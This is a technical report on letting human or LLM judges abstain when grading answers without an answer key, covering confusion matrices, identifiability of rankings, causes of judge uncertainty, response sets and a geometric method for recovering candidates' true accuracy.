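# Letting Judges Abstain from Scoring in Graded Evaluations

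## What a judge's scores can and cannot reveal without an answer key

Many evaluations have no answer key. Teachers grade essays by judgment, and mathematicians assess proofs the same way. Developers of large language models (programs that generate text) also lack an answer key when they compare systems on open-ended tasks, and they now give much of the grading to other language models, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. Human and model graders sometimes do not know what score an answer deserves. Most evaluations require a score anyway, but some let the grader abstain.

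The *judge* is the person or model that scores answers, and the *candidate* is the person or system that produces them. A rubric defines what each score means. The *true score* is the correct score for an answer under that rubric, and usually nobody observes it. The evaluator instead observes the judge's *verdict* on each answer, which is either a score or an *abstention*, an explicit statement that the judge assigns no score. The evaluator wants to use these verdicts to rank the candidates or to estimate an absolute level of quality, such as the share of a candidate's answers that are correct.

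The lack of an answer key is a problem for the judge as well as the evaluator. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a benchmark on which judges lost 5 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when they graded without a reference answer.

A single true score is an idealisation, because an answer may have several defensible ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that asking raters to pick just one in such cases loses information, even if they make no errors. Much of what follows assumes only that applying the rubric properly gives each answer one score.

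### The judge as a table of probabilities

Begin with *forced choice*, the format in which the judge must give every answer a score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a pass/fail judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. Those two error rates fill in the judge's *confusion matrix*, the table of probabilities of each verdict given each true score:

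| Verdict | Truly correct answer | Truly wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Fail | 0.10 | 0.70 |

In an example worked out for this report, the same judge scores two candidates, A and B. The share of a candidate's answers that are truly correct, π, is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. Out of 100 answers from A, the judge passes 54 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so A's pass rate is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.66. The same calculation gives 0.78 for B.

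Doing this for every verdict at once gives the mixture equation. If γ is the list of a candidate's verdict frequencies and the two θ's are the columns of the matrix, then

$$\gamma = \pi\,\theta_{\text{correct}} + (1-\pi)\,\theta_{\text{wrong}}.$$

A candidate's verdicts are an average of the judge's columns, weighted by the candidate's true-score shares. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same equation for any number of score levels, with one column for each level.

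The raw pass rate is six points too high for A and two points too low for B, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 12. Lee and colleagues work out the point where the bias changes sign. With these error rates, that point is 75% correct, so the pass rate is too high for any candidate below it and too low for any candidate above it.

The calculation used one matrix for both candidates. It therefore relied on *constancy*, the assumption that the judge has the same confusion matrix for every candidate. This is a strong assumption, and much depends on it.

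An abstention option adds a row. Suppose the same judge may now decline, and does so on 15% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones (worked here):

| Verdict | Truly correct answer | Truly wrong answer | Candidate A (π = 0.6) | Candidate B (π = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Fail | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Abstain | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The last two columns come from the mixture equation, which still holds. A pass or a fail is a *committed verdict*. *Coverage* is the share of answers that receive one, 79% for A and 82% for B. *Selective accuracy* is accuracy among committed verdicts. For A, the judge commits to a correct verdict on 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.70 of all answers, so its selective accuracy is 0.70 / 0.79, or about 89%, compared with 82% under forced choice. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) builds a grading system on this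 idea. Its judge commits only when a measure of its uncertainty is at or below a threshold, and the relevant error rate is the one among committed verdicts.

### Some uncertainty survives unlimited data

Candidate A's observed pass rate will typically be within about nine points of 66% with 100 answers, and within about one point with 10,000. An evaluator can reduce this sampling noise by asking more questions.

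Suppose the evaluator knows that the two candidates' pass rates under forced choice are exactly 0.66 and 0.78. These rates don't determine the candidates' true shares of correct answers. If the judge has the matrix in the first table, the shares are 60% and 80%. If the judge is stricter, passing 86% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones, the shares are 75% and 90%, since 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.06 is 0.66 and 0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.06 is 0.78 (calculated here). If the judge is perfect, the shares are 66% and 78%. Asking the candidates more questions cannot distinguish these cases, because the verdict frequencies are the same in all three.

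A quantity is *identifiable* if an unlimited number of verdicts would determine it. In this example π is not identifiable, but the order of the candidates by π is, because B leads under all three judges. Vossler and colleagues prove that this order is always identifiable in pass/fail scoring if constancy holds and the judge does better than chance, and that the guarantee no longer holds with three or more levels.

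If the judge's error rates are not constant across systems, pass rates may no longer rank the systems correctly. If the strict matrix applies to A, but B writes so persuasively that the judge passes 60% of its wrong answers and 90% of its correct ones, then B's pass rate of 0.78 corresponds to a true share of 60% correct, against A's 75%. This reverses their order, although the verdicts are the same (calculated for this report).

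A real judge's error rates can differ between candidates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judge models grade two candidates on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key makes the judges' errors visible. Fiedler measured the share of correct answers a judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, which is 0.6 for the judge in the first table. On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large reached 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's, where it could barely tell right from wrong. The second judge showed a similar gap. On mathematics questions the differences were small enough to be noise, so assuming that a judge's error rates are the same for both candidates can be a fair approximation in one subject and badly wrong in another. Where that assumption failed, correcting both candidates' scores with one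 shared matrix could produce a confident estimate in the wrong direction.

Standard error bars account for sampling noise, which Vossler and colleagues call *aleatoric* uncertainty, but not for ignorance of the judge's matrix, which they call *epistemic* uncertainty. To measure the effect of this omission, they ranked candidates on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MMLU-Pro, hiding the answer keys from the judges and then using the keys to find the true ranks. They first computed 95% intervals with the bootstrap, a method that resamples the data to gauge sampling noise. The share of these intervals that contained the true rank, called *interval coverage*, was 56% on GPQA and 47% on MMLU-Pro. A model that also allowed for uncertainty about the judges reached 89% and 100%, mostly by giving wider intervals.

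The evaluator needs information beyond the judge's verdicts to recover the true pass rate. If people label some of the answers, the evaluator can estimate the matrix and solve the mixture equation, which for A gives (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.6. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge with these error rates and a pass rate of 30%, a 95% interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 labelled answers, however many unlabelled answers the judge grades.

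### Reliability is a separate question

*Reliability* here means that verdicts are correct and repeatable, though test theorists often use the word for consistency alone. Reliability and identifiability can each occur without the other. A judge that passes 55% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones is hardly better than a coin flip, but under constancy it would give A a pass rate of 51% and B one of 53%, which ranks them correctly with enough data. Now suppose a judge's only fault is that it fails one in twenty of one candidate's correct answers. If 90% of that candidate's answers are correct, its pass rate is 85.5%, below that of a rival with 88% correct answers whom the judge grades perfectly. The judge ranks the two in the wrong order even though more than 95% of its verdicts are right. Both examples were calculated for this report.

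Repeated scoring can show whether a judge is consistent without an answer key, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong because a judge can repeat the same mistake. Model judges are often consistent. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that three independent verdicts on the same item were unanimous in 92% to 93% of cases. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge model assessed each of 774 incomplete pieces of work eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 705 of them.

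A judge's accuracy is hard to measure without an answer key. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short science answers so that the right verdict on every checklist item was known in advance, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them. A standard coefficient of internal consistency, which is calculated without a key, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how varied the answers were. Finding the judge's two error rates, the off-diagonal entries of a confusion matrix, required comparing its verdicts with the known ones. The judge credited 10.4% of the items that an answer lacked and missed only 0.1% of those it contained.

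An abstention option affects reliability fairly directly. If the judge declines where it would otherwise have guessed, the verdicts it does give improve, as in the rise from 82% to 89% above. Those verdicts may also be more consistent across repeated scoring, since the answers a judge wavers on are natural ones to decline.

Letting the judge abstain still leaves the absolute level unidentified. The evaluator gains a second free frequency for each candidate, but the matrix now has four unknown entries instead of two. In the table with the abstention row, replacing the "truly wrong" column with 0.28 pass, 0.45 fail and 0.27 abstain, and setting the true shares to 50% for A and 75% for B, yields exactly the same verdict frequencies (worked here). A's coverage stays at 79%, because it depends only on the count of abstentions. Its selective accuracy drops from 89% to 79%, however, and the evaluator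 cannot tell from the verdicts which figure is right. Constancy now also requires the judge to abstain equally often on equally good answers from every candidate.

### What counts as an abstention

All of this assumes that the evaluator can recognise an abstention in the data. Several other outcomes look like one.

A judge who gives an answer three out of five is claiming that it is middling, so a judge who has no idea how good the answer is should not give the same score. To guard against this, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in the open-source grading framework *Autorubric*, instruct judges "Do not default to middle options out of uncertainty" and give them a separate not-applicable option. For pass/fail criteria, they reserve the verdict "cannot assess" for cases such as a missing attachment or garbled text, and rule it out when the answer fails the criterion.

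Ties are used in formats where the judge compares two answers. A tie means that the judge considers the answers equally good, and the judge may be very confident of this.

A refusal usually comes from the candidate. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, and uses a judge model to detect when they do. A judge that reports "the candidate declined" is giving a verdict, not abstaining, and the verdict can be wrong. The judge was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. A judge model can also refuse to grade, for example because an answer contains dangerous material. Such a refusal doesn't show whether the rubric settles the score, so it belongs with the failed outputs.

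Some outputs fail because software cannot extract a verdict from the judge's text, and these failures can cluster on particular questions. In Zhu's experiment, 30 of 210 outputs failed to parse. All 30 came from three questions, two of which each lost all 14 of their answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes abstentions from calls that returned no usable verdict. One of its grading formats has no "cannot assess" option, so the judge must choose a verdict even when unsure. How a study handles these cases is worth reporting. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveyed 24 papers and found that the choice of accuracy measure was hard to separate from the handling of ties, invalid outputs and abstentions.

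The confusion can arise within a single study's data. Vossler and colleagues used the codes −1, 0 and 1 in two of their prompts, but 0 had a different meaning in each. For the multiple-choice questions of GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the judge had to say whether the candidate picked the correct option, with −1 for no, 0 for "unsure" and 1 for yes. For Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, −1 meant incorrect, 0 partially correct or borderline, and 1 correct.

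In the multiple-choice rubric, 0 is an abstention. Each answer is either right or wrong, so no answer has a true score of 0 and the confusion matrix has three rows but only two columns. In the mathematics rubric, 0 is a grade that some solutions deserve, so it has both a row and a column. Averaging the scores treats both kinds of 0 as halfway between wrong and right, which is roughly what 0 means in the mathematics rubric but has no basis in the multiple-choice one. How an abstention should count toward a final score is a separate decision. The mathematics prompt reserves 0 for solutions whose mixture of sound work and errors makes a definite judgment "difficult", and it offers no way to abstain. A judge that cannot follow a proof must still choose one of the three grades. It may well choose 0, which looks the same in the data as a 0 given deliberately for partial credit.

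## Why a judge may not know the right score

A judge may not know the right score because it lacks the knowledge to grade the answer, as when it cannot follow a proof. It may also be unsure because part of the submission is missing, the rubric can be read in two ways, or the answer falls between two grades. Sometimes a judge gives a different verdict when it grades the same answer again. These problems need different remedies, and abstention is the best one for only some of them.

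One school lab report can illustrate all of these reasons. A student timed a pendulum to measure the strength of gravity, and a judge grades the report against a list of criteria.

### Missing evidence

Suppose a criterion requires a report's graph to have labels on both axes, but the graph failed to upload. If the judge must choose pass or fail, it has to guess, and nobody reading the data can tell that guess from any other pass or fail. The judge should abstain, which also prompts the evaluator to look for the missing file. Only the file will settle the score, since neither a reference answer nor grading the report again would show whether the axes are labeled.

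If the student never drew a graph, however, the judge should fail the report, so the rubric must specify which omissions are the student's fault.

Human and model graders may also abstain for different reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a judge model typically returns "cannot assess" because the submission lacks evidence, while a human annotator does so because the criterion is ambiguous for that item. Even when both abstain on the same answer, they may be responding to different problems. Asking for a short reason with each abstention would reveal this.

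### Missing knowledge

The student writes that swinging the pendulum 0.4 radians to each side, instead of very slightly, lengthens its period by about 1%. This is correct, but a judge who doesn't know the physics can't tell that from the report. If forced to score it, the judge would again be guessing. Abstaining keeps the guess out of the data but leaves the score unknown. A reference answer can help the judge find the right score.

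In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two of the paper's authors rated GPT-4o's answers with the official answers and the relevant legal documents in front of them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes this to the supplied material, which made specialist legal knowledge unnecessary. It did not test the raters without that material, so the earlier finding that judges lost 5 to 18 points without a reference is more direct evidence that references help.

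A reference answer doesn't specify how much detail is enough. In the same study, a model judge rejected 15% of the answers that the human raters accepted, but accepted 3% of those the humans rejected. Some of the answers that only the judge rejected were consistent with the facts but underspecified, so the judge and the humans applied different standards.

When a judge lacks the knowledge to score an answer, having it grade the answer again does little to help. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. A different judge can help because it may have the missing knowledge.

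Abstention also works only if the judge can tell that it doesn't know the right score. A judge that misremembers the formula will confidently fail a correct report even if it is allowed to abstain.

### Unclear criteria

Another criterion is that the report "discusses sources of error". The student lists three sources but doesn't explain any of them. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether a list counts as a discussion.

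*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two ways instructions can fail to determine a single correct response. Instructions are *vague* if they rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "discusses" here, and *ambiguous* if they lack the context needed to work out what the speaker meant. The criterion "enough detail for the reader" is ambiguous if nobody has told the judge whether the reader is a classmate or a physicist.

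When a criterion is ambiguous, a judge that has to give a score picks one reading, and the verdict doesn't show which. Abstaining at least shows that there is a problem, but it can leave every report that only lists sources of error ungraded. It is better to rewrite the criterion, for example as "explains how at least one source of error affects the result", and grade the reports again.

Experts often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, pairs of experts decided whether each rubric criterion was present in answers to 101 tasks. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.589. Two of the three judge models tested agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.603 and 0.605. These figures don't show whether the disagreements came from unclear criteria or from mistakes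 or gaps in knowledge.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, gives a better hint that the wording matters. Agreement was highest on the parts of the grading scheme with structured criteria and lowest on presentation and form. The highest and lowest marks that blind reviewers gave the same answer were 23.9 raw points apart on average, a gap of several grade points. The judge model's marks were on average 10.8 raw points from the reviewers' mean. This is roughly as close as a reviewer's marks, since two reviewers who differ by 23.9 points are each about 12 points from their own mean.

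Disagreement among judges can help an evaluator find the criteria to rewrite. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that measuring how much several judges agree can identify items the rubric leaves open, without an answer key. Someone still has to read those items, because judges also disagree when some of them lack knowledge.

### Answers on the border between grades

The report also gets a score from 1 to 5 for the quality of its analysis. Suppose the rubric gives a 4 for "minor flaws" and a 3 for "a flaw that affects the conclusion". The report's method is sound, but one careless step weakens the conclusion. The judge has all the evidence and understands the physics, but still can't decide between 3 and 4.

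When a judge is torn between two neighboring scores, a forced choice records one of them, so the error is probably small. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared a judge model's scores with the combined labels of five experts on a five-level scale. They matched exactly on 66.7% of 135 examples and were within one level on 98.5%. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) found something similar with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. It matched the human grade on 227 of them, and on 277 when "correct" and "incomplete" were counted as the same grade, so about half of its disagreements with the human grader were between those two grades.

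When a judge knows that the score is 3 or 4 but not which, abstaining is usually a poor remedy because it discards what the judge does know. The judge could instead report both scores as acceptable, or the evaluator could add examples of answers just above and just below the border between them.

### Verdicts that change from run to run

If the judge grades the student's conclusion ten times and passes it six times, a single forced verdict is close to a coin flip. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that judge models' scores had low reliability across runs and were "almost arbitrary in the worst case". The judges described earlier were far more consistent, and their repeated verdicts were unanimous more than 90% of the time, so consistency is worth measuring for each judge and task.

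Grading an answer several times and taking the majority verdict helps only if the judge is right more often than wrong on that answer. If each run is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the majority of five runs is right with probability 0.84. If each run is right with probability 0.3, the majority is right with probability 0.16, so repetition makes a wrong verdict more likely (both figures calculated here). Repetition reduces noise but doesn't correct a judge's tendency towards the wrong verdict.

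A judge's scores may also vary because the criterion is unclear or the answer falls on the border between two scores, and in that case a split among ten runs is informative. The evaluator can treat a near-even split as an abstention, or look at the answer and fix the cause.

### Rating indeterminacy and response sets

Even a better rubric may leave more than one right score. Reasonable people may find a rude joke toxic or harmless even when toxicity is carefully defined. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls it *rating indeterminacy* when a rater may consider more than one rating reasonable. Evaluators usually choose a judge model by how often its ratings match people's. The paper examines whether this method still finds the best judge when everyone has to pick a single rating.

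*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, compares two prompt formats. In the forced-choice prompt for toxicity, the judge picks the one option that best applies from very toxic, toxic and not toxic. In the *response set* prompt, the judge picks all the options "that could reasonably apply", which may be one or several. The forced-choice prompt for another task tells unsure raters to "just choose the best category you believe the statement should be in".

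Forced choice loses information that extra raters can't restore. Simplify the question to toxic or not toxic. Let *t* be the share of raters who find only "toxic" reasonable, *b* the share who find both options reasonable, and *f* the probability that a rater who finds both reasonable picks "toxic" when forced. Then

$$P(\text{chooses toxic}) = t + f\,b.$$

Half of the raters might choose "toxic" for a comment because they form two camps that reject each other's view, so that *t* is 0.5 and *b* is 0. The same split could occur if everyone finds both options reasonable and flips a coin, so that *t* is 0, *b* is 1 and *f* is 0.5 (worked here). The forced choices are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, the response sets are identifiable from forced choices only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that every permitted response set contains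 a single option. An evaluator can fully specify the task by adding a "Maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever they find both "yes" and "no" reasonable.

The missing information matters because people and models can break ties differently. Suppose a judge and the human raters all find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment, but each must pick one. If the humans choose "not toxic" and the judge chooses "toxic", the judge appears to be wrong even though everyone holds the same view. Another judge with different views could match the humans' forced choices better.

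To see how often this matters, Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks. One was about toxicity, and three were about whether one statement follows from another. Four covered the relevance, coherence, factual consistency and fluency of summaries, one used a separate factuality dataset, and two covered properties of chatbot replies. The researchers had eight commercial models rate each item ten times to measure how often they gave each response.

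The researchers then considered using a judge to filter outputs, by deciding which to block, and to estimate what share of outputs have a property such as toxicity. In both cases, an item counts as toxic if the probability that a rater's response set includes "toxic" is at least some threshold τ. A good filter makes the same decisions as one based on the human response sets, and a good estimate is close to the share of toxic items found from those sets. For each measure of agreement, the researchers picked the judge that scored best on it and calculated how much worse that judge did at these tasks than the best judge available.

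The datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They varied a parameter β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option, such as "not fluent", would also have found the positive one reasonable. They could measure β directly for the models. When the models rated the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, so at the high end a model that answered "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" more than half the time.

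The choice of format often changed which judge looked best. The final version of the paper tested nine models, and selecting a judge by forced-choice agreement gave results up to 31% worse than selecting one by response sets. In an earlier experiment with five models, on toxicity alone, Guerdan and colleagues found a gap of 34%. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent. Picking GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in that estimate by 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1.

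The rankings did not always change. On one of the tasks about whether one statement follows from another, the same judge ranked first both on a forced-choice measure and at estimation. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

These results show that forced choice can do serious damage, but they are weaker evidence of how much it typically does. The researchers simulated the human response sets and deliberately sampled toxicity comments on which people disagreed. They also defined good performance in terms of response sets, which favours selecting judges by response sets. An evaluator who wants each rater's single best choice might rank the judges differently.

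Collecting response sets doesn't have to mean rating everything again. The researchers also estimated how forced choices map to response sets from a small sample rated in both formats (100 pairs according to the main text, 200 according to the appendix). The estimated mapping worked almost as well as the full mapping for selecting judges.

### What a response set adds to an abstention

Unlike an abstention, a response set records which scores the judge has ruled out. Suppose a judge grades 100 lab reports from 1 to 5, gives 80 of them scores that average 3, and can't choose between 4 and 5 for the other 20. If the judge abstains on those 20, their scores could be anything from 1 to 5, so the average for all 100 lies between 2.6 and 3.4. If it returns the set {4, 5} for each, the average lies between 3.2 and 3.4. These ranges assume that the judge's scores are right and its sets contain the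 true scores.

On a pass/fail scale, the only set with more than one score is {pass, fail}, which rules nothing out. If the judge uses it only when the rubric permits either verdict, an evaluator still learns more from it than from an abstention with no stated reason, which could also mean that a file is missing. A judge that lacks evidence or knowledge should therefore abstain rather than list every score, since it has no grounds for calling them all reasonable.

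Response sets require more data than single ratings because a five-level scale allows 31 different sets, and an evaluator has to estimate how often raters choose each one. Guerdan and colleagues converted their five-level summary ratings to two levels partly for this reason. They also warn that response sets may demand more mental effort from human raters, which would make the ratings more expensive.

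### Does a "don't know" option invite people to avoid effort?

Survey researchers have long debated whether to offer a "don't know" or "no opinion" option. The traditional case for it is that people without an opinion will otherwise make one up. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*), Krosnick and colleagues (2002) argued that the option also invites *satisficing*, which means giving an easy response instead of working out a good one. In nine experiments within three household surveys, people chose the option more often if they had little education or put little effort into answering, and more often late in the survey. Leaving it out did not make the reported opinions less consistent over time. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option may lose real opinions without improving the data.

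Some survey answers do not reflect a real opinion. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* argues that the effect of offering a "don't know" option depends on how much respondents know about the issue. If information is plentiful, the option may encourage satisficing, but it should reduce support and opposition alike, leaving the balance much the same. If information is scarce, omitting the option can produce more random answers, especially from less knowledgeable groups, and so bias the measured level of support.

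A hypothetical example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents have an opinion on a policy, and 42 of those 60 (70%) support it. The other 40 have no opinion and split evenly if forced to answer, so measured support is 62%. If exactly those 40 choose "don't know", measured support is 70%. Now suppose 20 people with opinions also choose it, to save effort. If 14 of them are supporters, the result is still 70%, from a smaller sample. If all 20 are supporters, measured support falls to 55%, further from the true 70% than the forced answers were. The option helps if it mostly removes guesses, but it can make the result less accurate if the people who choose it to save effort hold different opinions from the rest.

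The same danger exists in grading. A tired grader may abstain on long proofs that careful reading would have settled. A candidate who writes long proofs will then have fewer scores, and those may come from its easier questions. Unlike an opinion poll, grading usually has a true score to find, so even a hesitant verdict may be better than chance. There is therefore less reason to remove such a verdict than to remove an opinion that someone invented on the spot. Researchers need to test whether model judges mostly abstain where they would have been wrong.

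Evaluators can make abstention less attractive as a shortcut by requiring the judge to name the missing file, the fact it could not check or the two readings of the criterion. Those reasons also point to the remedy:

| Cause | What a forced choice records | Is abstention the right remedy? | What else works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | A guess, or a fail that may be undeserved | Yes, unless the omission is itself a failure | Finding the missing material |
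| Missing knowledge | A guess or a confident mistake | Yes, if the judge notices the gap | A reference answer or a more knowledgeable judge |
| Unclear criterion | One reading of the criterion, without saying which | Only as a flag | A clearer rubric, or a response set if several scores remain defensible |
| Border between grades | One of two neighbouring grades | Usually not | A set of acceptable scores, or examples near the border |
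| Variation between runs | One draw from a range of verdicts | Only if repeated runs stay split | Repeated grading |

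## Adding abstention to a pass/fail judgment

If a judge must pass or fail every answer, an evaluator can use its verdicts to rank the candidates but not to measure how good any of them is. Letting the judge abstain adds a third frequency, how often it abstains, which can help the evaluator detect a judge that treats candidates differently. If the judge also makes no mistakes when it passes or fails an answer, the evaluator can use the three frequencies to work out each candidate's share of correct answers without an answer key.

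### What forced verdicts reveal

Under forced choice, let *a* be the probability that the judge passes a correct answer and *b* the probability that it passes a wrong one. A candidate whose share of correct answers is π then has the pass rate

$$g = \pi a + (1-\pi)b = b + \pi(a-b).$$

Constancy means that *a* and *b* are the same for candidates A and B, so subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

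$$g_B - g_A = (\pi_B - \pi_A)(a-b).$$

A judge that does better than chance passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, so *a* − *b* is positive and the candidate with the higher pass rate must have the larger share of correct answers. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *LLMs Judging LLMs*, proves the same result geometrically. It draws the candidates as points on a line and the judge's two columns as the ends of a segment that contains them. Moving the ends changes how far along the segment each candidate lies, but not the candidates' order.

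The proof fails without the assumption that the judge is better than chance. A judge that passed wrong answers more often than right ones could produce the same pass rates from candidates whose true order was reversed.

The pass rates only loosely constrain the candidates' true shares. In the first section's example, A's pass rate was 0.66 and B's was 0.78. Any *a* from 0.78 to 1 and any *b* from 0 to 0.66 could have produced them, so A's true share could be anywhere from 0 to 85% and B's anywhere from 35% to 100% (worked here). The evaluator does learn a little more than the order of the candidates. Since *a* − *b* cannot exceed 1, the true gap between A and B is at least the 12 points observed. A third candidate with a pass rate of 0.72 must also have a true share exactly halfway between theirs, whatever the judge's *a* and *b*.

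Vossler and colleagues mention one exception. If the judge passes everything from one candidate and fails everything from another, constancy implies that the judge is perfect. Otherwise the level stays hidden however many judges the evaluator adds, at least if the evaluator looks only at each judge's own verdict frequencies. (Comparing two judges answer by answer can reveal more, which is a matter for pooling.)

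### When a judge may favour itself

The assumption that a judge has the same confusion matrix for every candidate is implausible when a model grades its own answers. Vossler and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the theorem, which makes this assumption only for candidates other than the judge itself. It requires at least two better-than-chance judges and at least four candidates.

Suppose models 1 and 2 are both judges and candidates, while models 3 and 4 are only candidates. The evaluator throws away each judge's verdicts on itself. Judge 1 can then rank models 2, 3 and 4, and judge 2 can rank models 1, 3 and 4, but neither has compared model 1 with model 2. Models 3 and 4 make that comparison possible, because both judges have graded them (numbers worked here):

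| Candidate | True share correct | Pass rate from judge 1 | Pass rate from judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.65 | discarded | 0.66 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.66 | discarded |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same pass rate, 0.66, but their judges have different standards. Judge 1 puts model 2 halfway between models 3 and 4. Judge 2 puts model 1 three quarters of the way from model 3 to model 4. A model's position relative to models 3 and 4, which both judges scored, doesn't depend on the judge, so model 1 is better.

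With only one shared candidate, the evaluator could tell whether each of the other two models was above or below it, but couldn't order them if both were on the same side. The same problem arises if models 3 and 4 are equally good, because they then provide only one point of comparison.

In their experiments, Vossler and colleagues excluded whole model families. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could not judge Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

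### A third verdict turns the line into a triangle

When the judge can also abstain, each candidate has three verdict frequencies, listed in the order fail, abstain, pass. They add up to 1, so each candidate is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for "always fail", "always abstain" and "always pass".

The judge's two columns are also points in the triangle. By the mixture equation, a candidate is a weighted average of those two points, so it lies on the straight segment between them. A candidate with 70% correct answers is 70% of the way from the "truly wrong" column to the "truly correct" one. Here is an example with two new candidates, C and D (worked here):

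| | Fail | Abstain | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Judge on correct answers | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Candidate C (π = 0.7) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Candidate D (π = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The ranking result still holds when the judge can abstain. Pass and fail rates are now shares of all a candidate's answers, including those the judge abstains on. If the judge passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, the candidate with the higher pass rate is better. Likewise, if the judge fails wrong answers more often than correct ones, the candidate with the lower fail rate is better. The evaluator can therefore rank the candidates without deciding how to score an abstention.

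The triangle also makes it possible to test constancy. If the judge has one confusion matrix for everyone, all candidates must lie on one straight line. Suppose a third candidate, E, fails 56% of the time. The line through C and D then requires E to have 26% abstentions and 18% passes. If E actually has 14% abstentions and 30% passes, no single matrix could have produced all three sets of verdicts. In general, three candidates lie on a line exactly when

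$$\det\begin{pmatrix} f_C & u_C & p_C\\ f_D & u_D & p_D\\ f_E & u_E & p_E\end{pmatrix}=0,$$

where *f*, *u* and *p* are the frequencies of fails, abstentions and passes.

Forced choice offers no such test. Pass rates always lie on a line, and a perfect judge could have produced any set of them.

Sampling noise will keep real frequencies from lining up exactly. With 1,000 separately sampled answers from each candidate, E would have to be about six points off the line for the departure to exceed twice its standard error (calculated here). The 12-point discrepancy above would therefore be strong evidence against constancy with 1,000 answers each, but not with 100.

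A failed test doesn't prove favouritism, because E's answers may be harder to grade. If E writes long proofs and the others write short ones, the judge may abstain on a larger share of E's correct answers. Constancy then fails, even if the judge would treat any particular proof the same way whoever wrote it.

Passing the test doesn't prove constancy either. Suppose E writes so persuasively that the judge treats a third of its wrong answers exactly as it treats correct ones. This moves E along the line towards the "truly correct" end of the segment. The test detects only departures that move a candidate off the line, so with two candidates it detects nothing, since two points always lie on a line.

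### Recovering the share of correct answers

The line shows the direction in which the judge's columns lie, but the evaluator needs an assumption to locate the ends.

Suppose the judge never passes a wrong answer and never fails a correct one, but may abstain at any rates, which the evaluator doesn't know. The "truly wrong" column contains no passes, so it lies on the edge of the triangle between "always fail" and "always abstain". The "truly correct" column contains no fails, so it lies on the edge between "always abstain" and "always pass". The line through two candidates meets those edges at exactly the points given by the two columns.

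In the example, going from D to C lowers the fail rate by 0.16, raises the abstention rate by 0.04 and raises the pass rate by 0.12. If we count that change as one step, the fail rate reaches zero 1.5 steps beyond C, at (0, 0.40, 0.60), and the pass rate reaches zero 2.5 steps back from D, at (0.80, 0.20, 0). These two endpoints are the judge's columns, which the evaluator has recovered from verdicts alone, and they are five steps apart. C is 3.5 steps from the wrong-answer end, so its share of correct answers is 3.5/5 = 0.7, and D's is 2.5/5 = 0.5.

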